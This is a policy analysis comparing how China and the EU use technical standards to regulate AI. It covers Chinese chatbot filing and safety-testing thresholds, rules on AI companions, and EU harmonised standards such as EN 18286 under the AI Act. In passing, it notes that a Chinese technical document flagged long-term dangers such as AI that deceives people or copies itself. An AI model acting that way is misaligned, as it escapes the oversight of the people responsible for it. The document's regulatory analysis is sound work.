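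The official timetables give only modest support to the common argument that recommended standards are faster to produce. Under the market regulator's 2022 rules, drafters normally have up to 18 months to submit a recommended standard for approval and 24 months for a mandatory one. Both normally go through at least 60 days of public comment. A mandatory standard can also move quickly when the government wants it to. The labelling standard went from public draft in September 2024 to final text in February 2025, although it had a head start because TC260 had published a practice guide on labelling in August 2023.

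The market regulator's 2020 rules require notice to the World Trade Organization when a mandatory standard departs from international standards and could significantly affect trade. Foreign governments can then comment on the draft. The Chinese rules do not require this step for recommended standards. Officials may reasonably value this exemption in AI, where few international standards set test scores, but this is an inference from the procedure.

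Industrial policy probably matters as well. China's guide to AI industry standardisation, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, presents standards as "solid technical support" for developing the industry. A ban on non-conforming services could work against that aim if the threshold were wrong.

Everything in a mandatory standard must be verifiable, which may explain more than any of these reasons. An inspector can measure the height of a label, but often needs judgement to decide whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable, and it would be hard to base a ban on the process requirements in GB/T 45654-2025. This is also an inference, but it fits the choice of labelling as an early subject for a mandatory AI standard.

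None of these reasons is easy to reconcile with Article 10, under which ministries "shall" make mandatory standards for requirements that protect life or national security. The risks in GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended standard, include threats to national security. In practice the authorities seem to treat the article as leaving them a choice, and the regulator has less need for a ban while it can hold up a developer's filing.

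China is starting to use mandatory standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In 2026 the Standardization Administration ordered work on 29 mandatory national standards, including *Basic Safety Requirements for AI Agent Applications*. The drafters normally have two years, which can be extended by one. They will have to write requirements for agents that an inspector can verify, which the committee that wrote GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended standard, did not have to do for chatbots.

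## How does a recommended standard become a condition for launching a chatbot in China?

Chinese law requires many developers to assess the safety of their service and file it with the CAC. GB/T 45654-2025 sets out in detail what such an assessment can cover, so the filing procedure can put pressure on developers to follow the standard.

### Which services have to file

The duty comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC issued with six other agencies. These rules apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. A company that uses a model only internally does not have to follow them.

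Article 17 adds duties for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The category comes from older internet rules aimed at forums, livestreams and other places where people can air opinions or organise, and the Interim Measures do not define it for AI. A general chatbot open to everyone almost certainly falls within it, but it is less clear whether a narrow tool does, such as one that writes captions for product photos. The April 2023 draft applied more broadly and would have required a security assessment before any generative AI service reached the public (Library of Congress, 2023).

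Providers in this category must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The filing duty is the older of the two, and *A Panorama of China's AI Regulations*, by the law firm Han Kun (2026), traces it to rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. The CAC runs a separate filing (*bei'an*) for generative AI services, so one chatbot can need both filings.

Article 17 requires providers to conduct the assessment in line with "relevant state provisions", but it does not specify what to test, how to test it or what score is good enough. Officials and applicants needed another text to specify these things.

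### From application to public list

The filing of a generative AI service has five main steps:

1. The provider assesses the service itself or hires an outside firm to do so, and writes a report.
2. It applies through the cyberspace office of the province where it is based.
3. The provincial office reviews the application, and then the national CAC does.
4. If the CAC is satisfied, it adds the service to a public list and gives it a number.
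5. The provider displays the model's name and number prominently in the product or on its details page.

If an app only calls a filed model through a programming interface, its developer registers it with the local cyberspace office and does not need a national review.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national filing and 955 applications or functions had completed local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services (September to October 2026)*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the national filing total at 748 at the end of 2025, including 446 added that year. The CAC therefore added 497 in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

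The list includes foreign companies and software that runs on the user's device. According to a headline beside Yicai's report on the new figures (2026), Apple had completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence, its built-in AI features, to iPads and laptops.

### What an unfiled service risks

Article 19 of the Interim Measures lets officials inspect a service and ask its provider to explain the training data, the labelling rules and the algorithm. Article 21 leaves most penalties to other statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those statutes set no penalty, officials can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. For services offered from abroad, Article 20 lets the CAC arrange "technical measures", which in practice means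 blocking.

According to a monthly newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree (2026), the first phase of a CAC campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 14,000 offending products by July 2026. The figure does not separate unfiled services from those with other faults, so it gives little indication of how likely an unfiled chatbot is to be caught.

The commercial loss may matter more than the penalties. Customers can see that a product has no number, and an app developer who builds on an unfiled model cannot use the easier registration route. A company that sells access to an unfiled model would therefore struggle to find buyers among developers of public apps in China.

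### The texts that describe the assessment

TC260 supplied the missing detail in February 2024 with *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (TC260-003). The document was not a standard under the Standardization Law, but Chapter 4 instructed providers that file to assess themselves by the method in Chapter 9 and submit the report.

Under Chapter 9, the provider marked each requirement in that report as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence or reasons. If the provider assessed itself, at least three responsible people had to sign: the legal representative, the person in charge of the whole assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. Signing would make it hard for an executive to blame the engineers later for a careless report.

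Under this method, a provider could depart from a requirement if it explained its own measure in detail and proved that it was equally safe. This comes close to the indicative reference that Li and Cui could not find in Chinese law. A report could also conclude that the service met the requirements only "partially". The document did not specify whether the CAC would accept such a report, which left the decision to officials.

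GB/T 45654-2025 grew out of this document, but none of its clauses repeats the instruction for providers to submit a report. Instead, according to its introduction, the standard "supports" work on filing and registration, testing and evaluation.

| Point | Technical document, February 2024 | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to filing | Assess under Chapter 9 and submit the report | "Supports" filing, testing and evaluation |
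| Signatures | At least three responsible people | No provision |
| Other measures with equal effect | Allowed, with proof | No provision |
| Building on another company's model | Only if that model is filed | No such requirement |
| Outputs free of listed risks | At least 90 percent | At least 90 percent |
| List of 31 risks | Binding part of the document | Appendix "for reference" |
| Pass marks for refusals | Requirement | Appendix "for reference" |
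| Long-term dangers, such as AI that deceives people or copies itself | Providers to pay close attention | No provision |
| Models that run on a device | No provision | Security module and updates required |

The national standard therefore has the higher formal status but the weaker link to filing. Its 90 percent requirement is in the main text, but it depends on a list of risks and a test method in appendices that are only "for reference". A provider could argue that it may test in another way, although a cautious one would avoid making that argument to the official reviewing its application.

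Neither the Interim Measures nor the CAC's latest announcement cites GB/T 45654-2025 or the technical document. The Interim Measures could not have cited them because they came first, but both TC260 texts mention the Interim Measures. Provincial offices handle the paperwork, and their forms or instructions may well name one of the documents. That would give the document practical effect without making it law.

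The law is thus linked to the standard by an open-ended phrase in Article 17, a statement of purpose in the standard's introduction, and the habits of officials. A provider challenging a refusal would struggle to show which legal text required it to reach 90 percent.

### What the assessor tests

The tests start with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the provider samples it. If more than 5 percent of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. It samples again after collection and may not train on any source above 5 percent. If a provider checks 1,000 pages from a forum and finds 60 with prohibited content, it has to leave out the whole forum, including the 940 acceptable pages.

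A provider whose sources pass the 5 percent test must still filter all the data it keeps. Appendix B of the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard suggests that assessors check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand and at least a tenth of the data by software. Of the data checked, 96 percent should be clean in the manual check and 98 percent in the software check. A provider that used only sources with 4.9 percent bad content and did not filter them would fail both checks.

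Two companion standards go into more detail. GB/T 45652 covers the security of data for pre-training and fine-tuning, and GB/T 45674 covers the work of the people who label data. GB/T 45654-2025 suggests, but does not require, using them alongside it when these subjects are the focus. Its only normative reference is to GB/T 25069, a glossary. The 2024 technical document cited the 2022 edition of that glossary, but GB/T 45654-2025 does not specify an edition.

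Assessors run the test of at least 1,000 outputs twice, once with people judging the answers and once with keywords or a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The model must pass both times. The standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any other processing, so filters added afterwards should not improve the score, though they may make the finished service safer than the score indicates.

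A model that refused every question would do well on such a test, so there is a separate test for refusals. The provider builds one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The assessor draws at least 300 from each. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, as well as gender and health. To pass, a chatbot therefore has to answer some questions about Chinese politics, and in a way the assessor finds acceptable.

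Providers should update all three question banks at least once a month. They should update the keyword list, which needs at least 10,000 entries, at least once a week. This lets the tests change faster than any committee could revise the standard.

### Which of the 31 risks are political

Appendix A sorts the risks into five groups, and Appendix B suggests how many questions to write for each risk.

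| Group | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | Subversion, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | Ethnicity, gender, age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | Copyright, trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | Harm to health, defamation, privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | Gross errors in medical information |

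Three of the risks in the first group are plainly political: inciting people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system; endangering national security and interests or harming the country's image; and inciting separatism or undermining unity and social stability. Two others, "false and harmful information" and "other content prohibited by laws", can be political depending on who applies them. The remaining three are terrorism or extremism, ethnic hatred, and violence or pornography, which AI companies elsewhere also try to filter out.

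Most of the other groups cover risks that are also recognized outside China. NIST's concerns include privacy and harmful bias, and a chatbot that gives dangerously wrong medical advice is a safety problem anywhere. But the list has no separate category for helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or for a model that escapes human control. The 2024 technical document told providers to watch for several of these dangers but included no test for them, and GB/T 45654-2025 omits that passage.

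The 90 percent threshold applies to all the risks together, with no minimum for any one of them. In a bank of 2,000 questions, the smallest that Appendix B suggests, a provider could include only 20 on harm to physical or mental health. A model that failed all 20 would lose one percentage point. On the same assumptions, the three plainly political risks would account for 150 questions, or 7.5 points. A model could fail all 150 and still pass if it answered nearly all the others correctly.

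That second model would probably fail the refusal test. The bank of questions to refuse must include at least 20 for each risk in the first two groups, so 60 of the 500 questions would cover the three political risks. A model that answered all 60 would refuse at most 88 percent of the bank, below the required 95 percent. The refusal test may not detect a similar failure on harm to health, because the bank does not have to cover it. The suggested tests are therefore stricter about politics and discrimination than about injury to the user, at least for a provider that writes only the minimum number of questions.

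### How much depends on luck

A sample of 1,000 is large, but luck still affects the result for a model close to the pass mark. Let p be the model's true rate, meaning the share of acceptable answers it would give over a very large number of questions. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least 900 acceptable ones in a sample of 1,000 is

P(pass) = Σ C(1000, k) p^k (1 − p)^(1000 − k), summed from k = 900 to 1,000

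where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of 1,000.

| True rate | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | Under 1% |
| 89% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% |
| 91% | 88% | 77% |
| 92% | 99% | 98% |

A model that falls short at 89 percent passes a single check about one time in six, while a model that meets the requirement at 91 percent fails about one time in eight. Adding the second check makes a substandard model much less likely to pass, but also makes a good model more likely to fail. These figures assume that the software judges answers as accurately as people do. If the software were too lenient, the second check would rarely fail a model.

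The size of the bank also matters. If it holds only 2,000 questions and the model always answers a given question the same way, the assessor sees half of the possible answers, so luck matters less. The 89 percent model then passes one check about 9 percent of the time, and the 91 percent model about 95 percent.

Repeated attempts are a bigger problem, because neither TC260 document limits how many times a provider may run the tests before writing its report. If the 89 percent model takes a single check five times, with new questions from a large bank each time, it has about a 60 percent chance of passing at least once. A provider that reported only its best result would appear to conform. Since providers also write the questions, a reported score is much weaker evidence than the same score on a test that an independent body designed and ran once.

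### Filing in practice

The CAC's announcement gives the number of completed filings but not of refusals, withdrawals or second attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a pass rate. This makes it hard to tell how strictly officials apply the 90 percent mark. Other evidence on practice comes mostly from city governments and consultants, which both have something to promote.

Beijing is the best-documented case. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported in February that the city had completed 216 filings, the most in the country, and credited one-on-one guidance from officials with the shorter wait. A month earlier, Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) put the city's share of all filed models at 30 percent. Many of China's AI companies are in Beijing, so that share is weak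 evidence of how helpful its officials are. But if guidance can shorten the average wait, how long a provider waits probably depends partly on which local office it deals with.

A recommended standard may also gain force through one-on-one guidance, without being cited. Before an applicant files, an official can explain which tests the reviewers expect. The applicant then runs those tests, so no formal refusal is needed.

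Companies can now hire agents to help with the paperwork. China Briefing (2026), published by a consultancy that advises foreign companies, reports that agents quote between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) for a generative AI filing. A large developer would lose far more than this if its launch slipped by a few months, but the fee and the wait are a more serious burden for a start-up with three employees.

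China Briefing also says that regulators often use recommended standards to judge compliance with binding laws. This is plausible and fits the wording of GB/T 45654-2025, which describes the standard as a reference for the authorities and outside assessors. But the claim is a consultant's general account rather than a record of particular decisions.

Providers may not follow the whole standard. In the note introducing its translation, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models. The standard requires a new in-house assessment after every important update, so a provider that updates its model every few weeks would be testing almost constantly. Officials see the report submitted with the application, but they can less easily tell what the provider does six months later.

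The standard probably binds applicants in practice on points that officials can easily check at filing, such as the main test results and the size of the question banks. It is less likely to bind them on matters an application shows little about, such as whether the people who reviewed the training data were properly instructed.

### Grading other AI applications

TC260 is extending this approach beyond chatbots. On 15 July 2026 it published a draft national standard on classifying and grading the security of AI applications. According to China Briefing, a developer or operator would first classify an application by where people use it, what task it performs and how capable and autonomous it is. It would then assign each risk one of five levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major", based on how likely the risk is and how serious its effects would be. The highest level would determine the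 overall grade. For example, a hospital's AI assistant rated "general" for data leaks but "major" for harm to patients would be "major" overall.

The draft's list of risks is broader than the one for chatbots. It covers computer systems, information, the physical world, ethics, and effects on how people think.

The grades would not be binding on their own, but other rules could easily refer to them. The Interim Measures already call for supervision by class and grade without defining the grades. A regulator could require a filing for applications at the top two levels, or a state-owned company could refuse to buy anything above the third level. China Briefing expects the standard to appear in procurement requirements before any law makes it compulsory, and advises companies to design their products with a target grade in mind.

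A future AI law could use the grades too. China dropped a comprehensive AI law from its 2025 legislative agenda in favour of pilots, standards and narrower rules. But Merits & Tree's newsletter lists a July 2026 statement by the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, on speeding up work on such a law. If the legislature adopts one that uses the grades, the committee that set the boundaries between them will already have made some of the most important choices.

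### Humanised AI services

China has also regulated AI companions through a broad rule, an assessment and a later standard. The Interim Measures on humanised AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Providers may not flatter users excessively, encourage emotional dependence or manipulate users into unreasonable decisions (Economic Information Daily, 2026, *New Rules on Humanised AI Interaction Take Effect*). They also may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

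Before launch, a provider must assess the service's safety and send a report to the provincial cyberspace office. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, it must do so again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The CAC has started to process services of this kind, including one in its September and October filings.

The rules do not define how much flattery is excessive. The Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China (SESEC), a project that the EU and the European standards bodies help to fund, noticed this problem in the draft. It expected national standards to follow, because a general document could not easily set numerical thresholds. When the rules took effect, a deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which runs TC260's secretariat, also called for supporting standards.

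The companies behind Doubao and Qwen, two of China's best-known chatbots, announced they would shut down the chatbots' custom-agent features on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. Doubao's notice mentioned only a product adjustment. But in Science and Technology Daily's *Humanised AI Services Must Not Cross Red Lines* (2026), Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University linked the decision to the agents' long-term memory and assigned characters, which can make users feel they are talking to a real person. With no agreed test yet, a provider could not easily tell whether thousands of user-made characters would comply, so withdrawing the feature was the safe course.

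The test for chatbots would not fill this gap. It counts acceptable answers one at a time, whereas dependence builds up over weeks of conversation in which each reply may be harmless. Ma Yufei (2026) makes this argument in a Legal Daily article, *How Should Technical Standards for Humanised Interaction Connect with the Law?*, and points out that reviewers who examine single replies cannot assess the character a company has designed, the timing and intensity of its emotional responses, or what it remembers about a user's weaknesses. A standard would have to measure the whole interaction, and it is unclear how an assessor could do that before launch, when the service has no long-term users.

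TC260 is nonetheless writing a standard, and this one will be mandatory. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) reports that the drafters plan basic and enhanced levels of requirements, and that the working group's leaders expect approval for publication in April 2027. The group has so far debated over-reliance on AI, the protection of children and whether users can delete what an AI companion remembers about them. Members have also objected to the parallel plan for a mandatory standard on AI agents, arguing that the technology is immature and the definition of an agent is still unclear.

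Once the standard for companions is in force, Article 25 of the Standardization Law will ban any companion service that fails it, regardless of the filing officials' judgment. The drafters will also have to decide which companies must meet the standard because, as Ma notes, one company may build the foundation model, another fine-tune it, a third run the service and a fourth sell the toy or phone people use to talk to it.

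## What does citation in the EU's Official Journal do to a standard?

A European harmonised standard gains its special legal effect when the European Commission cites it, which means publishing its number and title in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Companies remain free to ignore the standard, whereas China's planned standard for AI companies will bind every company within its scope from the day it takes effect. EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard written for the EU's AI Act to be cited, on 14 October 2026.

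### Why EU product laws leave out the detail

Until the mid-1980s, the European Community tried to write technical specifications into its directives. National governments had to agree on them unanimously, so a directive could take many years and technology could overtake it. In 1985 the governments agreed on a "New Approach", under which the law would state only essential requirements, meaning the results a product must achieve or the hazards its maker must deal with. Standards bodies would supply the detail in voluntary standards, and products that followed them would be presumed to meet the requirements (a "presumption of conformity"). According to the European Commission's guide to these rules, they now come under the New Legislative Framework, a 2008 package that also covers outside assessors and market inspections.

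The AI Act applies this division of labour to high-risk AI systems. Some are high-risk because they serve a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or border control. Others are products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of those products. Article 15 requires all high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it does not specify what level is appropriate for software that ranks job applicants or for software that recognises faces.

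The New Approach developed around hazards such as electric shock, for which engineers already had accepted tests. The AI standards also have to help protect fundamental rights, and the Commission wants them to include "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. It is hard to write such criteria for deciding when a hiring tool disadvantages one group of applicants enough to infringe their rights.

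### How EN 18286 reached the Official Journal

Under Regulation 1025/2012, the Commission first asks one or more of the three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which specialises in telecommunications) to write a standard by a deadline. They can decline the request. For AI, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law.

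In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the original request with one that matched the final text of the Act. It lists ten subjects: risk management, datasets, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The deadline for all ten was 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks after the Commission signed the decision. CEN and CENELEC also had two months to submit an updated work plan, so the plan could fall due about a week before the finished standards. The Commission can hardly have expected them to meet the August deadline.

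After the experts on JTC 21, the joint AI committee, write a draft, national standards bodies collect comments and vote on it in a public enquiry. The enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. That month, CEN and CENELEC had adopted exceptional measures that let them publish an AI standard straight after a positive enquiry vote. EN 18286 still went to a second, formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation, lists 12 July as the adoption date.

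The Commission then reviews the standard and, if the assessment is positive, adopts a decision to cite it, as it explained to the European Ombudsman during an inquiry into AI standards. Under Article 10(6) of Regulation 1025/2012, the Commission must cite the standard "without delay" if the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. A member state or the European Parliament can object formally, and the Commission can then refuse citation, restrict it to part of the standard or withdraw it. The Commission cited EN 18286 in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

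| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First request to enquiry | 22 May 2023 to 30 October 2025 | 29 months |
| Enquiry to adoption | 30 October 2025 to 12 July 2026 | 8 months |
| Adoption to citation | 12 July to 14 October 2026 | 3 months |

Most of the time therefore went on drafting, before the public enquiry began. The Commission's own review was comparatively quick.

The citation is a dated reference, so companies that follow a later edition of EN 18286 will get no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites that edition too. The presumption also ends if the Commission takes the standard off the list, and the enquiry draft warns users to check the list frequently.

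### What a company gains by following EN 18286

Under Article 40(1) of the AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements only "to the extent that those standards cover" them. The European Commission's *OJEU CITATION EC CHECKLIST*, which sets out what officials verify before citation, repeats this limit. An authority can rebut the presumption with evidence. Article 82 also lets authorities order action against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

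To show how far a harmonised standard reaches, its drafters usually add an Annex ZA, a table that matches its clauses to articles of the law. The enquiry draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), has the following coverage:

| Provision of the AI Act | Coverage in the enquiry draft |
|---|---|
| Article 11(1), first sentence: technical documentation | Covered |
| Article 17(1): quality management, including testing, data management and incident reporting | Covered, except as below |
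| Article 17(1)(g): risk management within the quality system | Only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9 |
| Article 17(2): adapting the quality system to the provider's size | Not covered |
| Article 72: monitoring after the system is on the market | Covered |
| Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Absent from the table |

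Suppose a company that sells software for screening job applications follows every clause of EN 18286. According to the draft, an inspector should presume that the company has sound procedures for testing the software, managing its data and reporting serious incidents. The company must still show by other means that its training data was suitable, that recruiters can oversee the software properly and that the software is accurate enough. The presumption would not cover unfair rejections of women, for example, which could happen even if the company had all the right procedures.

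EN 18286 mainly covers how a provider organises its work, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, which announces the standard's publication, overstates considerably when it says the standard "changes everything". The announcement more reasonably presents the standard as one of the first building blocks of a larger set.

Clause 4.4.3 of the draft also lets a provider meet each essential requirement through cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solution. For example, a maker of AI fall detectors could develop its own solution from an in-depth risk assessment. In practice, citation therefore points providers to a standard without requiring them to use it.

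CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026, but that adoption does not give certified companies the same presumption under the AI Act. The Commission told the two organisations not to base the AI Act's harmonised standards on ISO or IEC documents unless these were compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own risk criteria, whereas the resulting draft of EN 18286 defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

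### Does the presumption extend to quality management?

Article 40(1) limits the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems to the requirements in "Section 2 of this Chapter", which contains Articles 8 to 15. Article 17, on quality management, is in Section 3, and Article 72 is in another chapter. Read literally, Article 40(1) gives a company that follows EN 18286 a presumption only on technical documentation, which Article 11 covers.

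The Commission's 2025 request does not resolve this. One recital describes the presumption as covering the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Another adds Article 17 to the subjects that the standards should cover, without mentioning a presumption for it. The enquiry draft is also inconsistent, because it places the essential requirements in Section 2 but lists the parts of Article 17 under the heading "Essential Requirements" in its Annex ZA.

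The best support for a wider reading is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. It requires the Commission to request further standards for products covered by both the AI Act and another product law. These standards should help companies obtain a presumption of conformity with requirements or obligations in "Sections 2 and 3", so the legislators evidently thought a presumption could extend to Section 3. However, they left Article 40(1) unchanged, and the new provision concerns future standards rather than EN 18286.

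The Commission cannot settle the question in its citation decision, because an implementing decision cannot widen a presumption that Parliament and the Council have defined. A court may eventually have to settle it. The wording of Article 40(1) favours the narrower reading, but the wider one seems somewhat more likely to prevail because the Commission requested and cited the standard mainly for Article 17.

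The practical difference is probably small. An authority that rejected EN 18286 as a way of meeting Article 17 would contradict the Commission, which had to find that the standard satisfied the requirements it was meant to cover. Even without a formal presumption, a company could use the citation as strong evidence. The difference would matter most in a close case, where the result depended on who had the burden of proof.

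### When skipping the standard means hiring an assessor

The AI Act's strongest pressure on companies to use standards comes from Article 43, which governs conformity assessment. Providers of most Annex III systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, assess their own systems whether or not they follow a standard. The exception is biometric systems, including those that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions.

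A biometric provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the Section 2 requirements can do its own assessment or use a notified body. It must use a notified body if it has applied a harmonised standard only in part or not at all, or if no standards or common specifications exist yet. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, a notified body must assess the restricted part.

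The earlier cost example, in which following the standard cost a firm 400,000 and proving compliance another way cost 250,000, shows how much this matters. Suppose Article 43 now adds 200,000 for a notified body. The other way costs 450,000 before the firm counts any risk of rejection:

400,000 < 250,000 + 200,000 + pL, for any p ≥ 0

The firm saves money by following the standard even if officials would accept its other proof. It may also save time, since a firm that needs a notified body has to find one with the right designation and wait for an opening. These figures are invented, and a firm with an unusual system might still find the standard more expensive. But Article 43 is the clearest case in the AI Act of an optional standard that is costly not to follow.

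A provider that follows the standards in full can avoid independent assessment of some of the most intrusive systems the Act permits. This is reasonable if the standards are specific enough for a company to check its own work reliably. If they leave too much to the provider's judgement, a weak internal check will have replaced an independent one, putting the public at risk.

Biometric providers cannot assess themselves on the basis of EN 18286 alone, because it leaves most of Section 2 uncovered. They will first need standards or common specifications for risk management, data, accuracy and the other requirements.

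Article 43(3) creates a similar incentive for some products under the laws in Annex I. Toy makers, for example, can generally avoid using an outside assessor (a notified body) if they apply harmonised standards on toy safety. A maker whose toy contains a high-risk AI system has that option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2. Under the 2026 amendment, an AI safety component does not by itself require the maker to use a notified body, but the condition about standards remains, so the maker could still need one if there is a single gap in the AI standards.

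### Which standards are still missing?

The enquiry draft of EN 18286 names five other main standards, with "prEN" marking each as a draft:

| Subject | Draft | Articles of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | 10 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | 12 to 14 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 |
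| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 |

In October 2025 the risk management standard was still a working draft. None of the five standards had appeared when CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 in the summer of 2026, and iTeh Standards' catalogue still listed the risk management standard as under development. According to Longterm Wiki, the two organisations aimed to deliver the standards for the AI Act by the fourth quarter of 2026.

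Supporting standards cover bias, event logging, and how to evaluate systems that process language or images. Not all of them will have an Annex ZA or a citation of their own, but they can still gain legal effect through other standards. For example, the dataset standard normatively references the bias standard, prEN 18283, for the parts of Article 10 on finding and correcting bias. If the Commission cites the dataset standard, a company that wants the full presumption will also have to follow the relevant parts of the bias standard.

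EN 18286 took 349 days to go from enquiry to citation, counting from the day the enquiry opened. At that pace, a draft would have to enter its enquiry by about 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, when the duties for Annex III systems now begin. Providers would then have no time to put the standard into practice before the duties began. To give them six months, the enquiry would have had to open by mid-June 2026. CEN and CENELEC can save some time by skipping the second vote, but a draft that attracts serious objections in the enquiry may need extensive rewriting.

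### How late standards postponed the law

Under the original AI Act, the high-risk duties would have begun on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The July amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council give the late arrival of standards as a reason for both new dates, along with delays in setting up national authorities and systems for conformity assessment.

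Legally, the duties could have begun without the standards, because the essential requirements are in the Act itself and a provider can show that it meets them in any suitable way. The case for waiting is that each provider would have had to work out alone what level of accuracy was "appropriate", and authorities in 27 countries might have disagreed with its answer. A small company could have spent heavily on a method that its regulator later rejected. But the delay means that people whose job or loan applications go through these systems must wait 16 more months for the protection that the Act promised them.

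The wait will be longer for some systems. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a type and model before the duties begin, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until the design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could sell it for years without meeting the duties. This exemption may be less valuable for AI than for other products, because companies often update their software.

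The postponement also shows that an unfinished voluntary standard can affect a binding law. If legislators will not apply a law until its standards are ready, the experts on a standards committee can influence when it starts. The official documents contain no sign that anyone on JTC 21 stalled on purpose, and the European Commission called the subjects of the standards "technically complex and novel". But companies that benefit from a postponement can also send experts to the committee.

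Parliament and the Council reduced this influence by choosing fixed dates for the duties to start. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed that they start some months after it confirmed that standards or other support was available, and no later than the two dates now in force. If the standards are late again, the duties will begin anyway unless the EU passes another law.

The amendment also creates more work for the standards bodies. The further standards for products covered by two laws are supposed to build on harmonised standards the Commission has already cited for each law. Most of those do not exist yet for AI, so the standards bodies can't finish the further standards until they finish the current programme.

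### Should the Commission write the specifications itself?

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can adopt common specifications if it has requested a standard and the standards organisations have refused the request, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. The Official Journal must also contain no suitable citation, and the Commission must not expect one within a reasonable period.

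CEN and CENELEC missed the 31 August 2025 deadline, so the Commission could meet the first set of conditions for the standards still outstanding. It is debatable whether it could meet the last condition, because the drafts were progressing. In July 2026 Parliament and the Council listed both standards and common specifications among the support that was late.

Common specifications carry the same presumption as cited standards and also allow biometric providers to assess themselves. A provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, whereas one that departs from a harmonised standard only has to meet the law's requirements. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping parts of the common specifications.

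Supporters of wider use can point out that companies would no longer depend on committees that may run years late. The Commission also answers to Parliament for what it adopts, which a private standards body does not. In *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, published on the website of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, the European consumer organisation ANEC says standardisation should remain a technical tool that follows political decisions. It wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for whether harmonised standards comply with EU law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. This supports firm control over standards, but not necessarily having officials write the specifications.

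The main argument against common specifications is that the Commission's own staff would struggle to match the specialists whom companies and universities send to standards committees. The Commission would probably have to borrow from the committees' unfinished drafts or hire some of the same people. If officials often overrode the committees, companies might also stop paying experts to take part, which would delay the next set of standards even further. These drawbacks seem acceptable when the alternative is to postpone a safety law, but they are a good reason to use common specifications sparingly.

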